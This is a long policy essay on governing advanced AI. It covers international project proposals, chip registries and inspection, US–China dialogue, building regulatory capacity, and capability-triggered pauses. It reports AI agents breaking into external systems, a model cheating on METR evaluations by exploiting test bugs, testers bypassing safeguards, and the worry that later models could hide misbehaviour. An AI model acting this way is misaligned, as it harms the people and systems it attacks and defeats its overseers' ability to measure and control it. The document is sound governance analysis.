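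Which kind of project is most legitimate depends on who ought to have a say. Several elected governments together have a better claim to decide for the world than one does, and either has a better claim than a company's founders. But the nine founding states in MacAskill's plan have only about 9 percent of the world's people, and he calls the arrangement unjust to the rest. A UN project would represent nearly everyone, but he expects it to be harder to establish, require more concessions to authoritarian states and risk deadlock in the Security Council.

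Bostrom's remaining criticisms are that a national project would give China more reason to race than OGI would, and that shareholders can go to court where treaty partners often can't. The best reply is that courts mainly protect the value of an investment. MacAskill's founders would have more direct leverage, which an ally could use without going to an American court. They would have data centres on their own territory, a part in unlocking the models and control over essential supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

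The same advantages explain why the United States might agree to share. MacAskill lists threats that allies could make, such as withholding chip-making equipment or starting a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Belfield also considers a rival project but doubts that it would be credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on America for their defence. The plan works best if the allies' demands are modest, but the more modest they are, the closer the result is to a national project.

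Neither Bostrom nor MacAskill has a convincing offer for China. Under the Intelsat plan, China would get a promise about its sovereignty and a minority stake in a project designed to give an American-led group a monopoly. The United States promised Britain atomic cooperation in 1944 and ended it in 1946. A Chinese government that believed in an intelligence explosion would take a great risk by closing its own laboratories on those terms.

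MacAskill only tentatively favours an international project, and has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now gives more weight to the possibility that automated research will speed up AI only moderately, and that ordinary commercial pressure will be enough to make developers align their systems. In that case, a monopoly would have serious drawbacks, and the extra time it provided would be unnecessary.

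### What inspectors would inspect

Governments that don't trust one another enough to build AGI together might still agree to inspections. Belfield describes four institutions that could develop from one another, three for oversight and one for building AGI.

| Institution | What people would check | Who would check it | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier regulation | Large training runs, security, data centres and finished models | National regulators and outside auditors | An order to stop the run, sanctions, or no further access to advanced chips |
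| International AI Agency | Whether states and companies meet agreed standards | The agency's inspectors | A finding of non-compliance, on which states could act |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Who holds advanced chips, and where | Chip companies, with random audits | No more advanced chips until the state complies |
| Allied public-private partnership | The partnership's own training runs | Partner governments, from inside | Partners could withhold money, chips or energy |

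The partnership's row in the table is partly an inference, because Belfield designs the partnership to build AGI and describes the allies' leverage mainly as a way to join the project. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, companies do the work, and allies receive technology and contracts according to how much they pay. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

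Domestic regulation would start by requiring developers to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to begin, as companies do for rocket launches. Requiring permission before training would fill the gap the EU's AI Act leaves before a model's release.

An auditor could look for undeclared training runs by sending mathematical challenges to random chips. An idle chip would answer in time, while one busy with a secret run might not. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

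The international agency would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would both carry out inspections and offer access to AI. It could begin by checking whether companies keep their public promises, then move on to remote checks, and only later send inspectors into data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. The IAEA agreed on its model for thorough inspections only in the early 1970s, well over a decade after it began.

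An agency could also certify countries instead of inspecting companies, an approach that resembles the international aviation system. Inspectors would check that Brazil's regulator was competent, for example, and then trust it to supervise Brazilian data centres. This would be less intrusive, but it would provide little reassurance about a government that was running a secret AI project itself.

The chips agreement would supply the penalty that the agency lacks, because states whose AI regulation failed inspection could no longer import large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards. The sanction should start to hurt within a few years because chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

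A registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction, and reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start one. Auditors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 percent of chips were missing from their registered locations, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But auditors would not detect chips that a secret factory had never registered.

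Auditors could also check a chip's location remotely. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make it seem closer unless he has copied the secret key it uses to sign its answers.

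All of this assumes that better AI will keep requiring more computing power. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive otherwise. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) report in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that better methods in computer vision halve the computing power needed for a given result every six months. At that rate, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take a tenth as many in about twenty months, so regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds and monitoring more developers. The largest systems would still need the largest clusters, so inspectors could monitor the leading developers for longer than the rest.

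Belfield expects an agency of American allies that excludes China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese anger at chip export controls and Western fear of spying. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting one another's safety rules, but it couldn't tell Washington what was happening in Chinese data centres or reassure Beijing about American ones. This matters because fear of a rival's project is one of the main reasons to race.

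### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the IAEA has never inspected everyone, including the great powers, which is what advocates of an "IAEA for AI" often have in mind. Its intrusive inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have not accepted anything comparable. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat non-proliferation and verified limits as separate strategies, and compare both with an international monopoly.

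Under non-proliferation, a few powerful states keep the technology, agree on some norms for using it, prevent others from getting it, and give them access to its benefits in return. This approach has the best historical record for a powerful military technology. It suits powerful states because they keep their advantage, and it needs less inspection because tracking goods across borders is easier than monitoring how people use them at home. But it also permanently divides the world into those who have the technology and those who don't.

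Whether the club would make the world safe depends on how its members behave. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, they gained little from another thousand warheads and could agree to limits. AI developers might reach a similar point if they learn to align one class of systems and gain little from building more capable ones. If each more capable system brings a further large advantage, club members will go on taking risks, and keeping everyone else out will only reduce the number of people taking them.

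Verified limits would address that danger by restricting the great powers' development too. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers accepted such limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. The major powers that joined the Biological Weapons Convention already had a more useful substitute in nuclear weapons, and the ban helped them keep their lead over smaller states. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defence when the technology barely worked, then withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

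Any limit also has to satisfy a condition about time. If *D* is the time inspectors take to detect a secret project, *R* the time governments take to stop it and *B* the time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement is secure only when

*D* + *R* < *B*

Suppose detection takes four months, the response three, and the secret project eight. The governments stop the project with a month to spare. If AI researchers shorten the project to five months, the governments are two months too late, even though the inspectors detect it just as quickly. An intelligence explosion would reduce *B* just when the agreement mattered most. Simple rules shorten *D*, because inspectors can spot a forbidden data centre much faster than they can work out whether a permitted one is doing forbidden work.

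The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which an American government committee published in 1946, used similar reasoning. It concluded that inspection alone could not make national nuclear programmes safe, and proposed that an international authority control the whole process, including the uranium mines. Inspectors would then only have to detect anyone else mining uranium. The plan failed, as did the Baruch Plan that followed from it.

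An international AI monopoly would simplify inspection in the same way. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, an unauthorised cluster big enough for a frontier training run would be suspicious whatever its owner said. But the monopoly would have to be genuinely international, because a state that captured it would control the technology without competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn of this risk, and a project in which one country holds 52 percent of the equity would be easier for that country to capture.

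They also argue that caps let laggards catch up, a problem that supporters of pauses rarely consider. If everyone must stop at the same level of capability, several rivals, rather than one, may end up a step away from a dangerous breakthrough, and any of them could be tempted to cheat. Caps would therefore be easiest to agree on before anyone has a large lead, but could be most dangerous if kept for a long time.

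Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say whether an export-control club, an inspectorate or a monopoly is the most feasible strategy. That seems right for the great powers, but the three strategies need many of the same tools. A chip registry, for example, would help with any of them, so a government can support one now without choosing a strategy. The registry would still affect the choice, because one run by American allies would make it easier for them to form a club.

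### What exists at the end of 2026

No body yet has the power to inspect AI development around the world. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities in a yearly report. The Assembly also set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel resembles the UN's climate science panel more than the IAEA, since its members can't enter a data centre or demand a company's records. Its reports could still help with one objection to an AI agency, which is that governments disagree about how serious the dangers are.

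The United States and China began separate talks on AI in September 2026. Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that officials held the first dialogue during a round of trade negotiations. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised another exchange by November, while Beijing called it AI and promised one in November.

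On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the United States and China would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

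The summit's most specific result was about military use. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. An unwritten norm between two powers fits the non-proliferation strategy, in which members of a club keep a technology and agree on how to use it. But without a text, it is unclear what counts as involvement, and an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour might qualify. The public accounts of the summit describe no agreed method for testing models.

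The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve little else. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could have prevented retaliation. But Washington could explain the incident only if it knew what had happened, and during the summer even the developers sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The channel therefore depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments quickly and honestly.

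The United States has continued to restrict China's access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited remote use of certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Washington licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Under Belfield's chips agreement, China could regain access by accepting inspection of its largest training runs. Neither government has publicly proposed that exchange, though the United States already controls much of the chip access it would have to offer.

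## Building government capacity before writing detailed rules

A government can hire engineers and demand reports from its own companies without another country's consent, which a chip deal with a rival would require. Most of the plans described so far depend on this domestic capacity. Bostrom leaves the regulation of AGI companies to a host government, and Belfield starts with national regulators. Both plans need officials who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

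*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes making this preparation the main task of AI policy for now. Winter and Bullock, who work at the research organisation LawAI (Institute for Law & AI), want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate later. Their strategy leaves open what the eventual rules should be.

### The four assumptions

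The argument needs four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A transformative technology with both civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

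Winter and Bullock use "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They don't defend the first assumption, but their argument depends on only a weak version of it. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) says that even a small chance of transformative AI within about fifteen years is enough.

The fourth assumption matters most. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful powers all take time, and the European AI Office's slow start is evidence of this. If a government could assemble a competent agency in a month, it would lose little by waiting.

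The second assumption creates a difficulty for the strategy, because without knowing what future systems will do, nobody can be sure which skills and powers a regulator will need. Winter and Bullock suggest choosing measures that would help in many possible futures. They accept that this still involves prediction, though less than writing detailed rules does.

### Against leaving it to the market

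Some libertarian writers, such as Adam Thierer, want "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and otherwise leave developers alone. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for this view because they think overregulation of nuclear power deprived the world of much clean energy and probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But people who dislike the rules on reactors don't usually want a free market in nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as its developers expect, states will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared state is likely to intervene harshly or badly.

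Anyone who wants light regulation therefore has a reason to want competent regulators. This argument works only if governments will intervene anyway. A libertarian who thinks officials intervene because they have the staff and powers to do so will draw the opposite conclusion.

Governments that rely on private regulators still need public ones. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and separately Dean Ball, have proposed that governments license private bodies to oversee AI companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea but point out that somebody in government must still decide which private regulators are competent and take licences away from those that aren't.

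### Against precaution

A strict precautionary principle would forbid transformative AI until its developers proved it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because a ban can also do harm, for instance by delaying medical or economic progress. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against the downsides of not regulating.

A harder argument for precaution is that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. They reply that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the overall danger, because authoritarian states would keep developing it, and that advanced AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

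The first reply is much weaker if rival states can agree on limits and check compliance. The second shows that the stakes are large on both sides, but not that they are equal. Finally, Winter and Bullock rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak evidence about extinction, because people can only observe a history in which it hasn't happened.

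They also object to anticipatory governance, in which regulators predict a technology's harms and write rules for them before they occur. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Early rules are also hard to remove, because people organise themselves around them.

### What makes the strategy radical

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. They would fund a measure even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. A measure with a 5 percent chance of success breaks even if its benefit would be twenty times its cost (1 ÷ 0.05). A $100 million programme would therefore have to bring $2 billion in benefits if it worked, which is tiny compared with the effects of an industrial revolution.

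Nearly every plausible measure passes this test, so the test can't help a government choose among them. Governments still need priorities because both money and skilled staff are limited. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and an engineer who joins one office can't work for another.

### What each measure buys and costs

A transparency duty requires companies to publish information, while a reporting duty requires them to give it to an agency in confidence. Academics and campaigners can scrutinise what companies publish, but full publication would reveal trade secrets. With the information from both duties, officials can decide later whether to investigate a developer, order an audit or write a binding standard. Complying takes companies little work. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would have had to send the Commerce Department roughly one email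 every few months. The companies didn't oppose the idea, though they asked for changes and stressed that the information must be handled securely. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Whistleblower protection lets officials act on a danger that a company hasn't reported. California protects employees who report lawbreaking. Its SB 53 also protects those who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Some serious dangers involve no lawbreaking. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and caused great harm without breaking the law. They support a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect anyone who tells a suitable agency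 about a substantial and specific danger. The drawbacks are some frivolous lawsuits and, if the law is too broad, lost trade secrets.

Evaluations let a government judge for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, instead of taking the developer's word for it. Winter and Bullock want Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, and write it into law. Testing requires staff and computing power, and it can also go wrong, a risk they don't discuss. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

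Security standards preserve the option of holding a model back, because an order to delay its release achieves very little once foreign spies have copied it. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, and would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. They consider the burden on companies small. However, a developer that depends on government contracts might effectively have to comply.

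Flexible definitions let officials change which developers a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. The drawback is that unelected officials decide whom to regulate, and small companies can't be sure they will stay exempt. Winter and Bullock suspect that legislators added the fixed threshold to reassure those companies. Winter and Bullock would limit what agencies may decide and keep agencies answerable to elected politicians.

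The other measures depend on technical hiring, because governments need staff who can understand the reports and run the tests, but private salaries can be many times higher than public ones. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of outside experts that the US government could call on in an emergency. For the EU, they suggest faster recruitment with less pressure to share posts among nationalities. The cost is mostly public money, including pay for people who may have little to do until a crisis comes.

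They also want Congress to decide on a federal approach before overriding state AI laws, and then to override only those that conflict with it. The ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in 2025, would have put nothing in their place. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably have been slow either to repeal the ban or to write federal rules.

### A dangerous capability inside a company

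These measures depend on one another, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into the control systems of electricity grids. Employees already use the model to write code, and the company plans to release it in six weeks.

Suppose first that the regulator has expert staff and legal authority, and that the company must report the result within 72 hours. The regulator knows by day 3. Its engineers repeat the tests in a secure facility, and by day 12 they have confirmed the danger and found that the company's safeguards don't stop it. The regulator orders the company to postpone the release and restrict internal use. It also warns grid operators and equipment makers in confidence. After they fix the flaws, the regulator's engineers test the model again on day 60, and the regulator lifts the order. The company has lost about three weeks of sales.

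Without the reporting duty, the regulator may hear nothing until the release on day 42, or until somebody attacks a grid. A whistleblower might tell it sooner, but it can't rely on that. Disclosure of real incidents has been slow. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but officials didn't disclose it until late September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

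A regulator without expert staff gets the report on day 3 but can't tell whether, for example, the test used an unrealistically weak copy of a grid controller. Officials can trust the company, spend weeks finding a contractor with a security clearance, or stop the release as a precaution. They might allow a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and an anxious official with little information will probably prefer to block. This supports the claim that better-informed governments can regulate more lightly.

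A regulator with reports and experts but no authority will understand the danger by day 12. It can warn grid operators, which may prevent most of the harm, and ask the company to wait, but a company with a competitor close behind may refuse. The legislature would then have thirty days to pass an emergency law.

The weakest part matters most. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the regulator has a 90 percent chance of learning about the danger in time, an 80 percent chance of judging it correctly and a 10 percent chance of being able to stop the release. If these chances are independent, the regulator succeeds about 7 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1). Better staff, who judge correctly 95 percent of the time, would raise that to less than 9 percent. Raising the chance of being able to stop the release to 50 percent instead would raise the success rate to 36 percent.

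Most of the measures above give the government better information and staff. LawAI's announcement of its *Radical Optionality* strategy (2026) also lists legal authorities among the things to build quickly, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because presidents could abuse them. Their caution is understandable, but legal authority is the hardest of the three for a slow legislature to supply quickly. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, which could fill some of the gap. So could a narrow power to delay a single model for thirty days, subject to court review.

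### What twenty governments have built

The broadest evidence on existing capacity comes from Schwab and colleagues' study of twenty "AI middle powers", places that have no frontier developer of their own but some influence over how people use and regulate AI. The sample includes the UK, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union.

Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each relevant provision, they recorded who had to do what and whether it was binding. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and recorded 205 cases where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

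The documents name 144 bodies with some part in governing AI. Governments created only 31 of these for AI, and most of the rest are ministries or regulators that already had other responsibilities. Nine are counted as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those are institutes with no enforcement powers.

Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models. Only one, the EU's AI Office, can act on what it finds, and none has a stated duty to watch for breaches of prohibitions. More than half of the 127 prohibitions don't mention any way of detecting a breach. So a government may employ people who could detect breaches but not have assigned them to do it.

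Testing and reporting rules have similar gaps. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Only the EU and South Korea have binding evaluation duties that apply to the company that built the model. Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable reporting duty needs a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious incidents gave both a deadline and a consequence. No binding provision required anyone to report a near miss, so the company in the invented case could have stayed silent in all twenty jurisdictions as long as nobody had been harmed.

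Several governments already follow roughly the sequence that radical optionality recommends. Schwab and colleagues describe the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and others as putting "capacity first, obligation deferred". The record so far suggests that governments will create testing bodies fairly readily but won't automatically give them authority. They may still do so, since the oldest of these bodies is only about three years old.

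The study covers what documents require, not what people do. A Japanese interviewee said that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates could lose its licence for ignoring its regulator's guidance. In such places the formal count understates the government's influence. Elsewhere the count may overstate that influence, because the researchers didn't measure whether bodies with strong powers had the staff or budget to use them. They also excluded defence and national security, where some of the strongest powers and best experts may be.

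The sample isn't random, and the researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. The paper is a draft. An AI model proposed the coding for about four-fifths of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

The sample's most important limitation for this topic is that it excludes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. A middle power may lack authority over a developer because the developer is in California, rather than because the country's legislators were careless.

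### What the UK institute can and cannot do

The UK government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is probably the best test of what a government body can do with expertise but no authority. Winter and Bullock report that it receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI. Its staff test leading models before release for capabilities that include carrying out cyberattacks and helping with dangerous biology and chemistry.

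The AI Security Institute's testers also try to get round the models' safeguards. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Developers can use such results to fix their models, and ministers can see which risks are growing. The institute's report isn't meant to recommend policy.

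The institute tests models that developers choose to submit under voluntary agreements. It has no statutory mandate and can't make a company hand over a model, change it or delay its release. Ministers can't easily act on its behalf either, because Britain has no comprehensive AI law. The government has also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

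In September 2026 the institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said only American organisations could use. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

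On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents this as the end of an American block, but Politico described only a request. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

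A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would protect the institute if a company changed its mind about testing, but it wouldn't cover a model offered only to Americans.

Narayan also announced plans to use a cybersecurity bill to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services. If so, the government in the invented case would hear from the electricity company once an attack had happened, with no earlier warning from the developer.

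### Objections and replies

Governments may never use the capacity they build. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, and treat the expense as a kind of insurance. That is a fair answer if transformative AI never arrives, but it doesn't address the danger that officials will keep collecting information instead of acting on it when transformative AI does arrive. The strategy calls for regulation once the need becomes clear but doesn't specify what evidence would make it clear, so officials who disagree about that could always ask for one more study. Settling some of the conditions for action in advance would reduce this danger.

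Libertarians worry instead that an agency that receives quarterly reports might ask for monthly ones, then for a say in what companies build. Bullock compares this to giving the government a hammer and promising it won't start imagining nails, and admits he can't rule out abuse. He and Winter reply that tests and reports are not strong powers in themselves, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

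White House supervision offers little protection when the White House itself is responsible for the abuse, as Winter and Bullock think it was in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They note that a sudden national AGI project would go better if the government already had good information and qualified staff. But the same information and staff would also make it easier for the government to seize a company, which is what the foreign investors Bostrom describes are afraid of. Legal limits on how officials may use companies' reports would help, and a legislature could adopt them when it requires the reports.

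Developers might like the strategy because it postpones binding rules. They accepted the idea behind the Biden reporting rule, some have asked for audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a larger CAISI. They may simply find these measures cheap and sensible, but a company can also cite a growing institute as a reason not to require licences.

Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules can support these measures and keep campaigning, since stricter rules have no realistic chance in the near future. Company support also makes the measures easier to adopt, which is an advantage by Bostrom's standards. However, Winter and Bullock judged the prospects for stricter rules in April 2026, before the July incidents and the Sanders–Casar bill, and may already be too pessimistic. They also take a position on timing by advising governments to hold back on detailed rules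 for now. A good test of a company's motives would be whether it also supports giving officials the power to act on what it reports.

Politics may also prevent governments from building neutral expertise. A reader commenting on Bullock's article argues that building it has become harder in the United States since 29 June, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Experts who can lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding may learn not to report it. CAISI never had independence from the president, because it is part of the Commerce Department.

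Elected politicians can restrain an agency that goes too far, but they can't be relied on to protect findings they dislike. Some of the measures offer partial protection. Transparency duties let outsiders check official claims, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can also test models if developers let them. State agencies and foreign institutes add expertise, although the White House's request in September showed that a government can interfere with them too. Spreading the work across several bodies duplicates effort and stretches scarce experts, but one administration would find it harder to silence all of the bodies.

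## Commitments and pauses triggered by AI capabilities

Even if several independent bodies agree that a model is dangerous, officials may put off deciding what to do about it. They can make part of that decision in advance through a conditional commitment, which is a promise or legal duty to take a stated action once someone observes a stated AI capability or event.

### The five parts of a commitment

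A complete commitment has five parts:

1. a measurable trigger, such as a test score or a type of incident;
2. an observer who checks whether the trigger has occurred;
3. an agreed action, such as stopping a training run;
4. an authority that can enforce the action on someone who would rather not take it;
5. a condition for ending the action.

Many promises lack most of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The trigger is a change in the company's own opinion, so nobody else can tell when it has occurred or make the company act on it.

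*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers resume paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds. Its four versions differ in who has the authority to make developers pause. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure supports it. Developers could instead agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. With a shared auditor, a company loses less by honestly reporting a failed test, because its competitors have to stop too.

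### A threshold that depends on the scoring

Even a precise trigger can fail. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

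The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating than it had in any public model evaluated with the same basic set-up, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts. The last column below applies an invented rule that a company must pause once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour trigger |
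|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Missed |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Crossed |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Crossed |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR didn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

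A company that wanted to avoid pausing would choose the first row, while a campaigner who wanted a pause would choose one of the others. Writing the scoring rule into the commitment beforehand would prevent a dispute over which row to use but wouldn't make the measurement accurate. A 40-hour trigger would be a poor choice for this test even if the model never cheated, because few of the tasks are long enough to show whether a model has reached it.

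METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. Expert judgement of this kind may be more reliable than any single number, but a company can dispute it more easily, so a commitment that relies on it must name the expert whose judgement counts.

A commitment can also state what happens when nobody can get a reliable measurement. Let *p* be the probability that the model has really passed the threshold, *C* the cost of an unnecessary pause and *H* the harm from missing a necessary one. Pausing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

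*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If missing a necessary pause would do nine times as much damage as pausing unnecessarily, the company should pause whenever the probability that a pause is necessary exceeds 10 percent. Under such a rule, unreliable data would often be a reason to stop and run better tests.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model, with the full cyber capabilities reserved for a small group of testers.

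A trigger that counts detected incidents of misbehaviour could stop working just as the danger increases. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

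Until February 2026, Anthropic had a general pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this decision itself, and the old policy gave no outsider the power to enforce the pledge.

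One argument for the change is that a pause may let a less careful developer take the lead. But under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause in a close race, which is when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. A commitment to pause that has to hold in a close race needs an authority outside the company to enforce it.

OpenAI paused work twice in the following months, both times after incidents. After finding in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It announced this two-week pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company itself decided when to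 stop and when its new safeguards were good enough to restart.

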